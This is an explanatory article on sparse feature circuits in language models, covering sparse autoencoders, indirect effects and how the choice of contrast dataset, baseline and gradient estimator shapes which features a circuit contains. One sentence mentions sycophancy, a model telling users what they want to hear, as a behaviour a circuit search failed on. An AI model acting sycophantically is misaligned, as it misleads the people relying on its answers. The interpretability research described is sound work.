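# Sparse feature circuits and how they depend on the contrast dataset

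## What a sparse feature circuit is

A sparse feature circuit is a graph that explains how a language model produces one behaviour, such as favouring "is" over "are" after "The teacher". Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a second, much smaller network has learned to pick out. People can often name these features, for example "plural noun". The edges show how one feature influences another later in the model. Researchers usually find a circuit by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and looking for the features that account for the difference in its output. The method comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), by Marks, Rager and colleagues. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

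### The transformer and its neurons

A language model takes text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this running sum as a shared channel, the residual stream. After any one layer, then,

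new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part carries information between positions, so the position before a verb can receive information about a noun several words back. It has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions it reads from. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It uses matrix multiplication to expand the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the list back down to the original size. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into probabilities. Since each layer only adds to the stream, an early layer's contribution can directly affect any later layer.

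A neuron is a single number in one of these lists. Circuits built from neurons, the obvious units of explanation, are hard to read because most neurons have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Learning that a neuron matters for verb agreement tells us little if the same neuron is also active on Korean text.

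Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could represent more features than they had dimensions, for example five features in two dimensions. The directions that represent these features cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another. But if each feature is rarely active, two are seldom active at once, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. Each neuron then helps represent several features.

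It is still an open question whether superposition is the main cause of polysemantic neurons in large models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) points out that a simple rotation of perfectly separate features also makes neurons polysemantic, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also treats superposition as a hypothesis. The method below needs only the weaker assumption that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set.

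### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such a set of directions. It works on a model that has already finished training and leaves that model's weights alone. Given an activation x from some place in the model, it produces the decomposition

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is a vector of d numbers at one token position. Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed vector of length one that is the same for every input. The feature's activation, fᵢ(x), is a zero or positive number that measures how strongly the feature is present in x. "Sparse" means that nearly all the activations are zero for any particular x. The bias b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the SAE error, the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, which has far more features than x has dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries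 64 times as wide as x for Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs about eight times as wide as x.

To compute the fᵢ, the SAE subtracts a bias from x, multiplies by a matrix, adds another bias and sets negative results to zero. (The Gemma Scope SAEs use a learned cut-off for each feature instead of zero.) Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

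‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction, that is, the decomposition without its error. The distance ‖x − x̂‖₂ penalises poor reconstruction, while the sum of activations penalises the use of many or strong features, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The vᵢ have to keep length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty for free, by making every activation small and every vector long. No one supplies a list of concepts. Researchers name the features afterwards, by looking at the texts on which each one is most active and at the words it makes more likely.

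Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so each dictionary holds 32,768 features. In the attention layers, Marks and colleagues counted between 127 and 215 active features on an average token. That is less than one percent of the dictionary, but still too many to read through comfortably by hand.

### The error, and how features become nodes

The same researchers put the SAE error in Pythia-70M at between 1 and 15 percent of the variance of the activations. Li and Subramani (2026) rebuilt feature circuits on Gemma-2-2B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and found that the SAEs left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at layer 0 but 53 percent at layer 22.

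Without the error term, the circuit would be tidier but would describe a different model. Replacing x with x̂ throughout changes the outputs, and an explanation of the altered outputs may not hold for the original ones. With ε(x) included, the right-hand side equals x exactly and the model's output is unchanged. Keeping the error also helps show where an explanation is incomplete, because a large share of the effect is attributed to the error when a behaviour depends on something the dictionary has missed. However, each error is a vector of d numbers with no label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count these uninterpretable terms among their reasons for preferring neurons.

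A computation graph shows which quantities in a calculation feed into which others. In the ordinary graph of a transformer, the output x of an MLP layer is one node. Marks and colleagues compute every fᵢ(x) and ε(x) and replace x with their sum. The sum equals x, so the model's output doesn't change, but the graph now has a separate node for each feature and one for the error. An experimenter can change any of these nodes while the rest of the model runs as usual.

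When an experimenter changes a feature, the error has to keep its old value. The error is defined as x minus the reconstruction, so recomputing it after the change would cancel the change exactly. The experimenter changes the error only when treating it as a separate node.

Each node is a feature at a particular token position, at least when all the prompts follow one sentence pattern. A "plural noun" feature at the second word and the same feature at the fifth word are therefore two nodes. Pythia-70M has six layers. With SAEs on the embeddings and on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, there are 19 dictionaries and over 600,000 candidate features at each position. An edge joins an earlier node to a later one that it influences. The circuit is the small part of this graph that matters for the behaviour being studied.

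### Clean input, contrast input, metric and indirect effect

To decide what matters, Marks and colleagues start from two prompts. The clean input is the prompt on which the behaviour needs explaining, in their example "The teacher". The contrast input is the prompt they compare it with, "The teachers". (Papers also call it the patch, corrupted or counterfactual input.) A collection of such pairs is a contrast dataset. They also need a metric, a single number computed from the model's output that stands for the behaviour:

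m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x).

This is the logarithm of a ratio, so a value of −2 means that the model gives "is" about 7.4 times the probability of "are", and +2 means the reverse. The metric depends only on that ratio. "The teacher" could also continue with "said", and if the model moved most of its probability to "said" while keeping the ratio of "is" to "are", m would not change.

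The importance of a node a is its indirect effect on the metric:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with node a set to its contrast value) − m(clean input).

This takes three runs. The experimenter runs the model on "The teachers" and records the value of a, then runs it on "The teacher" and records m. In the third run, the experimenter uses "The teacher" again but replaces a with the value from the first run, lets the later layers compute from it, and records the new m. The word "indirect" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal mediation. Changing the noun affects the output through many routes, and the indirect effect isolates the part that passes through one node.

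An example with invented numbers may help. Suppose m is −2 on "The teacher" and +2 on "The teachers".

| Node | Value on "The teacher" | Value on "The teachers" | m after the swap | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun feature | 0 | 6 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Singular-noun feature | 6 | 0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Education feature | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Switching on the plural feature pushes the model towards "are", as does switching off the singular feature, which supports "is". The education feature has the value 4 on both prompts, so swapping it has no effect. The effects of all nodes need not add up to the full difference of 4 between the prompts, because if an early feature works by activating a later one, the same influence is counted in both scores.

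Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over the dataset and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They select edges the same way. They estimate the effects from gradients because a separate run for each of several hundred thousand candidates would take far too long.

### From heads to features

Researchers compared pairs of prompts before feature circuits existed. The first circuits found in transformers had whole attention heads as nodes. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found two kinds of head that together continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. A head in the second layer uses that information to find C, and the model predicts C.

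Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, for sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a program that works backwards from the output and removes every edge whose replacement barely changes the metric.

Heads and MLP layers are large units, however, and the same ones appear in the circuits for nearly every task. Li and Subramani built circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With one of their two scoring methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit (5.4 points with the other method). Such a circuit can be important for a task without revealing much about how the model does that task in particular.

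SAEs offered smaller units. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which included a small algorithm, made up of features, for matching parentheses. Marks and colleagues name it as an inspiration. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into thousands of features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Marks and colleagues combined the two lines of work. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, covered only Pythia-70M, and the final version, presented at ICLR in 2025, added Gemma-2-2B. Both use subject-verb agreement as the main test case.

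Researchers now dispute how much features improve on neurons. Marks and colleagues compared the two where their SAEs were attached, which for an MLP is its output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the MLP, before the multiplication that returns them to the size of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each of these neurons separately, which makes them more likely to be individually meaningful. With an improved scoring method, they found circuits as small and as faithful to the model as those built from SAE features. Li and Subramani found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B were about as task-specific as neuron circuits but smaller, averaging 226 nodes compared with 2,242. Part of this size difference arises because they kept the top tenth of candidates in both cases, and there were far fewer candidate features than neurons.

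Circuits made of neurons also depend on the contrast input, because the indirect effect is defined by comparing two prompts. Any neuron or feature with the same value on both prompts scores zero. Li and Subramani's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B hold 425,984 features, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 differed between the two prompts of a given pair and so could get a nonzero score. Most of the others were presumably inactive on both prompts, and leaving those out does no harm. But a feature the model needs also scores zero if it is equally active on both prompts. For example, the model may be unable to predict a verb without a feature that marks "teacher" as the subject of a sentence, but if that feature is equally strong on "teachers", it cannot enter the circuit.

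If the contrast is "The cars" instead of "The teachers", features for people also differ between the prompts, and those that affect the choice between "is" and "are" can join the graph. If nodes are set to zero instead, with no contrast prompt, the subject feature could also join. The model and the clean input are the same in all three cases, so a published feature circuit might partly reflect the contrast researchers chose, and a different contrast might have given a different graph.

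## Choosing the contrast dataset

A node with the same value on both prompts has an indirect effect of zero, so a node's indirect effect reflects both how much its value differs between the prompts and how much the model's output depends on it.

### One model, several circuits

An invented model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that four features determine the metric:

m = −0.5 f₁ + 0.1 f₂ + 0.2 f₃ + 0.4 f₄.

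Feature f₁ marks a singular noun, f₂ the topic of school, f₃ any noun and f₄ a plural noun. As before, a positive m means the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

| Prompt | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher" | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −0.7 |
| "The teachers" | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | +2.9 |
| "The doctor" | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −1.0 |

Since m is a weighted sum, the indirect effect of a feature is its weight times the change in its value. With "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the contrast, f₁ falls by 4, with an effect of −0.5 × −4 = +2.0, and f₄ rises by 4, with an effect of 0.4 × 4 = +1.6. The other two features don't change. The next table shows the same calculation with other replacement values and a threshold of 0.2.

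| Replacement values | Effect of f₁ | Effect of f₂ | Effect of f₃ | Effect of f₄ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "The teachers" | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.6 | f₁, f₄ |
| From "The doctor" | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | f₂ |
| Zero | +2.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0 | f₁, f₂, f₃ |
| Average of the three prompts | +0.67 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.53 | f₁, f₄ |

The circuits from "The teachers" and "The doctor" have no feature in common, although the model and the clean input are the same. Feature f₃ adds 1.0 to m on all three prompts, but only the comparison with zeros finds it. That comparison misses f₄, which is already 0 on "The teacher". All four calculations are correct. The plural contrast finds what makes the model treat "The teachers" differently from "The teacher", and the doctor contrast finds what makes it treat "The doctor" differently from "The teacher". Presenting either result as the model's whole circuit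 for choosing between "is" and "are" would be a mistake.

### Minimal pairs and unrelated text

Most researchers use minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one way. Marks and colleagues adapted theirs from an existing dataset so that only the grammatical number of the subject changes, even in longer prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars".

A small change to the contrast prompt can change which components the search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Contrasting this prompt with its Italian translation would locate where the model represents the prompt's language, while contrasting it with "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that deal with the landmark. They also compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader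 of", which can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not those that only detect a political leader or the need to answer with a country.

The same two researchers list several contrasts for the name task from the previous section, indirect object identification (IOI). Their clean input is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", with the answer "Mary". If Mary gives the milk instead, the answer changes to "John" and moves from the second name to the first. If the two names also swap places at the start, the answer is still "John" but is again the second name, so this contrast can't reveal a component that tracks only the answer's position. They recommend narrow contrasts like these for exploring a model, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit afterwards.

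The opposite choice is to use unrelated text. Topic, grammar and sentence length then all differ at once, which lets many more features score, including those for "any noun" or "this is a question", but the scores no longer show which difference mattered.

### How a benchmark fixes its pairs

Two researchers who use the same clean inputs but different contrasts are therefore in effect studying different tasks. In *MIB*, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the "counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". They explain that if the contrast for an IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the correct name to a random one, rather than simply producing the correct name.

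They therefore give every clean input a fixed set of contrast inputs and publish the pairing. Each IOI prompt has eight contrasts, some of which reorder the names or introduce new ones. In one clean input, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, and the prompt breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". In the contrast used for the circuit ranking, Bob offers the nail, so neither Nick nor John is the right answer. Addition problems have seven contrasts. For 27 + 64, one changes a single digit (24 + 64), and another removes the need to carry (21 + 60). Multiple-choice questions about colours have nine, which vary the object, the colour, the position of the correct option or the option labels. A set of school science questions has only format contrasts, because the wording of the questions varies too much to match them token by token.

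Fixed pairs make the ranking fair, since nobody can score better by picking an easier contrast. But the ranking can't show whether a circuit would hold for a different contrast, because every circuit is tested on the same one.

Using more than one contrast can also help separate the steps of a computation. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with two contrasts, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. They concluded that models choose an answer soon after reading the last option and later work out which letter to output. These steps would have been harder to tell apart with a single contrast that changed both the symbol and the content. The choice of contrast may matter less in other cases. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of a protein language model, it affected the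 compactness of the circuits more than the underlying mechanism.

### Zeros and averages as contrasts

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts the replacement value as one of six choices that define an ablation. It lists zeros, averages and random noise as alternatives to values from a second prompt. Each of these alternatives is also a contrast, even if nobody wrote a prompt for it.

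When Marks and colleagues have only a single input, they compare each feature's activation with zero, as if on an imaginary prompt where the feature is absent. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a neuron or an attention head. Zero is a better choice for SAE features, because nearly all of them are zero on any given input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) names them as the exception to the usual objection to using zeros.

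Using average activations as the baseline compares the prompt with a typical one, which depends on the dataset. All three prompts in the example contain a noun, so the average of f₃ is 5 and its effect is zero. If f₃ averaged 1 over general text, its effect would be −0.8 and it would be included in the circuit. The average may also be a value that never occurs. In the example, f₁ is always 4 or 0, but its average is 2.67, which matches neither a singular nor a plural noun.

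*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) cites an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations it could actually have. Values from another real prompt avoid this problem, but each value is only guaranteed to be realistic by itself. If f₄ comes from "The teachers" and everything else from "The teacher", the model receives a noun that is both singular and plural.

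Mueller and colleagues compared contrast prompts with averages, using the same gradient-based scoring method for both. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from that of the full model, with 0 as the best score. Circuits found with contrast prompts scored 0.03, and those found with averages scored 0.29. The researchers say they expected this advantage because the test also uses contrast prompts, which accounts for part of the gap. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, and averages were slightly better at identifying its true edges, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The evidence for contrast prompts is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests.

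### Making the pairs comparable

The scoring methods subtract clean values from contrast values position by position. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *CircuitKIT* that the two prompts must therefore have the same number of tokens, with the answer at the same position. If the contrast to "The teacher" were "The new teachers", the second position would have a noun in one prompt and an adjective in the other. Features could then score highly just because a word had moved. Their software library drops misaligned pairs by default. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested.

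Format can matter as much as length. The search in *CircuitSteer* (2026) failed completely on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the contrast text lacked the multiple-choice format of the clean prompts.

The metric also has to fit the contrast. Replacing "The teacher" with "The doctor" barely changes a metric that compares "are" with "is". A metric that compares "teaches" with "treats" might work better for studying how the model handles professions. Seth and colleagues recommend finding a circuit with contrasts that change the correct answer. They save rewordings that don't change the answer for testing the circuit later.

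Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a difference between two log probabilities, as in the examples here. Components that raise both answers equally don't affect this difference, and it changes roughly in proportion to what a component adds to the residual stream. Plain probabilities don't change proportionally, since the same increase in the model's raw score for a word may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the difference can also mislead. On "The teacher", the model favors "is", so an intervention that merely damages the model and evens out its probabilities will raise m, just as switching on the plural feature does. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

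Finally, the model should be able to do the task. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small answered 92 percent of the IOI prompts correctly but only 6 percent of the colour questions. For a competition based on the benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*) kept only model-task pairs with at least 75 percent accuracy. The contrast inputs need the same check. Gemma-2-2B answered every original colour question correctly, but only 70 percent when random letters labelled the options. In a separate part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues drop an example if the model fails on either input, so the resulting explanations may not apply to the model's mistakes.

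### What changing one node at a time misses

Even a good contrast can miss nodes if the experimenter changes only one node at a time, because in a real model the effect of one feature can depend on another. This problem doesn't arise in the four-feature model, where m is a sum and each feature's effect is independent of the others.

Mueller illustrates overdetermination with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one throw at a time would identify neither throw as a cause. The same can happen in a network. Suppose a later feature takes the larger of two earlier features' values, both 4 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input. Replacing just one of them with its contrast value leaves the later feature at 4, so both earlier features score zero, even though replacing both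 would lower it to 0.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this simultaneous kind of overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. A related problem does occur in the IOI circuit of Kevin Wang and colleagues, where some attention heads copy the correct name to the output and backup heads take over when an experimenter disables those heads. The backup heads usually compensate only partly, by about 70 percent according to Heimersheim and Nanda, but this still makes the original heads look less important than they are.

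It can help to run the experiment in reverse, starting from the contrast input and restoring one clean value at a time. In the example with the larger of two values, restoring either one raises the later feature to 4, so both show an effect. But the reverse experiment fails when the later feature needs both earlier ones, because restoring only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither direction can fully recover both kinds of structure. The indirect effect that Marks and colleagues use runs in the original direction, so their circuits may lack "either one is enough" structures.

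The contrast also affects how much the two directions disagree. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings correlated at 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrast swapped the two names, but about 0.51 when it used different names altogether. They also prove that the disagreement can be no larger than the product of how far the contrast moves the node, how far it moves everything that bypasses the node, and how sharply the later computation curves. Minimal pairs keep the first two factors small, which is another reason to use them.

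Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions can stay hidden. Let a and b be the values at two sites, with clean values a₀ and b₀, and let the first determine the second by b = ka + c. When the experimenter changes a, the model recomputes b, so b − ka − c stays at zero. When the experimenter changes b, a stays at a₀. In both cases

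(a − a₀)(b − ka − c) = 0.

Adding any multiple of this product to the metric would not change the result of any one-site experiment, although it could change the result when both sites change. More generally, a cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and one-site experiments can fix only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30 percent undetermined. With five sites, the undetermined share is 71.4 percent.

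Those figures apply to an idealised linear connection. The same three researchers then analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Experiments that changed only one site always gave some information about the interaction, but in 171 of the runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when both sites changed.

To see whether such an interaction is actually large, they measured one in the IOI circuit. One group of heads there steers the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. Write Y(u, v) for the metric when a steering head has output u and a copying head has output v, with 0 for the clean output. The interaction is

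T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

which is zero if the two effects simply add. In the median run T was only 2.62 percent of the copying head's typical effect, though its largest value within a run had a median of 17.4 percent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of their interactions were too close to rounding error.

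This is reassuring for one connection in a small model. It doesn't conflict with the evidence on backup heads, because the experimenters fixed the outputs of both heads, so the copying head's output couldn't change in response. It also doesn't measure interactions between SAE features.

### Causes that leave no trace in the output

Another difficulty is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have survived without it anyway. Similarly, one feature can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. A method that keeps only nodes with a large effect on the metric will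 leave out the first feature.

Marks and colleagues published a circuit for how Pythia-70M predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Mueller found that its layer 3 feature for "next number in the sequence" had no incoming edges to explain where it came from. He reran the method with that feature's activation as the metric. The new circuit showed features for particular numbers at layer 0, series of numbers at layer 1 and increasing series at layer 2.

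It also included features for numbered citations, probably because the prompts contained many such citations. Keeping every local cause would soon make a graph unreadable, and some of those causes would describe the dataset more than the behaviour. Mueller recommends keeping some local causes and using more varied prompts to filter out the incidental ones.

### Changing several nodes together

Joint interventions can recover some of the effects that one-at-a-time changes miss. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) change sets of heads together while holding a random selection of later heads at their clean values, so that any backups among them can't take over. In the IOI circuit, ordinary scoring gave the main name-copying heads an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. The joint method reversed the order, giving 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

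Testing every set is impossible, since GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form more than 10⁴³ possible sets. The researchers instead train a score for each head. They draw sets according to the scores, measure each set's effect and raise the scores of heads in effective sets. The sets start large, to catch effects that need several heads, and then shrink to tell apart the effects of individual heads. On five tasks in three models, ranking heads by these scores found circuits whose removal harmed their own task more, and other tasks less, than gradient-based rankings did. The experiments ranked only attention heads, which are far fewer than SAE features.

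Mueller suggests a rule that needs less computation: keep a node if removing it weakens the behaviour or if adding it where it was absent produces the behaviour. Testing each node both ways and counting any change in m above the threshold would find all four features in the invented model. Setting f₁, f₂ or f₃ to zero changes m by more than the threshold, and setting f₄ to 4 raises m by 1.6.

A joint intervention that takes its values from a contrast prompt can still miss features that matter. If every feature in a set has the same value on both prompts, replacing the whole set reproduces the clean run. For example, f₃ is 5 on both "The teachers" and "The doctor", so no combination of values from these prompts can show that it matters. To find it, a researcher needs a contrast prompt without a noun, or a replacement value that doesn't come from either prompt.

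## Scoring features and the connections between them

A contrast dataset defines an indirect effect for every node, but there are too many nodes and edges to measure one by one. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which software can calculate for many nodes at once. A gradient is the change in the metric m per unit of change in a node, for very small changes.

The algorithm adds the SAEs to the model, estimates the effect of each node and then of each edge, combines the results across prompts, and discards whatever falls below a threshold. An important feature can be lost at several of these steps.

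### Adding the SAEs without changing the output

Software calculates gradients by working backwards from the output through every operation that led to it. Marks and colleagues replace the activations with their exact decompositions into features and error. The features are then part of the computation that produces the output, so the software can calculate a gradient for each of them too.

By default, the software would give every feature a gradient of zero, because the recomputed error cancels any change to a feature. The researchers avoid this with a stop gradient, which makes the software treat the error as a constant when computing gradients.

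Earlier layers influence x, and part of their influence ends up in the error. Treating the error as a constant removes this part from their gradients. Marks and colleagues restore it with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient of the rebuilt activation directly to the original activation. Earlier nodes then have exactly the gradients they would have in the unmodified model.

Much of a feature's effect on later features can pass through the SAE's reconstruction error. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, predicted how changing one feature affects the features two layers later. When the change passed only through the features of the SAE in between, the prediction had a relative error of 0.884, where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. When it passed through the model's full activation, the relative error was 0.053.

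### Estimating an effect from one gradient

The simplest estimate is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for ordinary model components. For a node a, it is

estimated effect = (slope of m with respect to a, on the clean input) × (contrast value of a − clean value of a).

Scoring the nodes takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to record their values, and one backward pass to find the slopes, however many nodes there are. For a feature, the slope measures how fast m changes as x moves along the feature's direction. Even a feature that is inactive on the clean input has a slope, so the plural-noun feature can get a score on "The teacher".

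In the four-feature model of the previous section, the slopes are simply the weights and the estimates are exact. Real models curve. Suppose instead that a singular-noun feature f affects the metric through

m = −f / (1 + f),

and that f is 4 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers". The feature favours "is", but with diminishing returns, so the first unit matters much more than the fourth. Replacing 4 with 0 raises m from −0.8 to 0, an exact effect of +0.8. The slope at f = 4 is only −0.04, so attribution patching gives −0.04 × (0 − 4) = +0.16. With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the circuit would omit a feature whose true effect is four times the threshold. Taking the slope at the contrast value would be just as misleading, because the slope there is −1 and the estimate would be +4.

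Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like". Attribution patching was generally accurate for both features and errors. The main exceptions were the layer 0 MLP and the early layers of the residual stream, where it underestimated effects. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites Nanda's explanation for similar failures with whole components: activations in the residual stream are large, and the model rescales them before each use, which breaks the straight-line assumption. Underestimating effects in these places would tend to remove the beginning of a circuit, where features often respond to particular words.

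More recent evidence suggests that gradients usually predict the direction of an SAE feature's effect correctly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, zeroed single features in four combinations of model and SAE. Where zeroing had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical ranking of activations ordered the features by how strongly they were associated with the task. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. One backward pass closely predicted both results, though Guo, Li and Chen chose this example after seeing the overall results. A gradient estimate with the correct sign can still put a feature on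 the wrong side of a threshold.

### Averaging gradients between the two values

Marks and colleagues get better estimates from integrated gradients. Instead of one slope at the clean value, they take slopes at N = 10 evenly spaced points between the contrast value and the clean value:

estimated effect = (1/N) × (sum of the N slopes) × (contrast value − clean value).

The formula printed in their paper omits the factor 1/N, which the method requires. Arora and colleagues include it when they restate the method, as does *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how features develop during training. Without this factor, every score would be about ten times too large. The ranking of the nodes wouldn't change, but a threshold of 0.1 would in effect become 0.01.

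The table applies these estimates to the curved example.

| Method | Average slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replacement | – | +0.80 |
| One slope, at f = 4 | −0.040 | +0.16 |
| Ten slopes, at f = 0, 0.4, …, 3.6 | −0.254 | +1.02 |
| Ten slopes, at f = 0.2, 0.6, …, 3.8 | −0.197 | +0.79 |

The points in the third row follow the published formula, which includes the contrast value but stops a tenth of the way short of the clean value. The estimate is too high here because the curve is steepest at the contrast end. Moving each point to the middle of its interval nearly removes the error without adding computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends this change for a similar method that scores edges. With midpoints, the error shrinks with the square of the number of points, so doubling the points cuts it to about a quarter, compared with about half for endpoints.

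For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found that using ten points significantly improved the estimates, including those for the early layers. The extra computation is moderate. Nodes that don't depend on one another, such as all the features of one dictionary, can share runs, but nodes in successive layers need separate ones. Using ten points for each of Pythia-70M's 19 dictionaries therefore takes at most 190 gradient calculations per pair of prompts.

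Sharing runs between features slightly changes what the score measures. All the features of a dictionary move together from their contrast values to their clean values, so each feature's slope is measured while the others are also partly changed. The scores therefore divide the effect of replacing the dictionary's whole output among its features. If either of two features in the same layer is enough to support a behaviour, both can get a nonzero score, even though replacing just one of them would have no effect.

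More interpolation points don't always produce a better circuit. Arora and colleagues list results from the MIB benchmark for edges between whole components of Llama 3.1, where 0 is again the best score. Circuits from single gradients averaged 0.08 over five tasks, while circuits from the interpolation that Marks and colleagues use averaged 0.16. This is a reason to check the estimates again for each new model and type of node, although the comparison doesn't cover SAE features.

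### Relevance patching and corrections for curvature

Jafari and colleagues propose relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. It scores a node by multiplying the change in the node's value by a modified gradient. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the part of an activation function that controls how much of its input gets through. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the same contribution twice.

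The curved example shows why this can help. The expression −f / (1 + f) is f multiplied by −1 / (1 + f), which equals −0.2 at the clean value. Holding that second factor constant gives a score of −0.2 × (0 − 4) = +0.8, which is exact only because the contrast value is zero. If f were 1 on the contrast prompt, the exact effect would be +0.3, while RelP would give +0.6 and attribution patching +0.12. The accuracy of an estimate therefore also depends on the contrast.

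RelP can estimate the effects of whole components much more accurately than attribution patching. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP's scores. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

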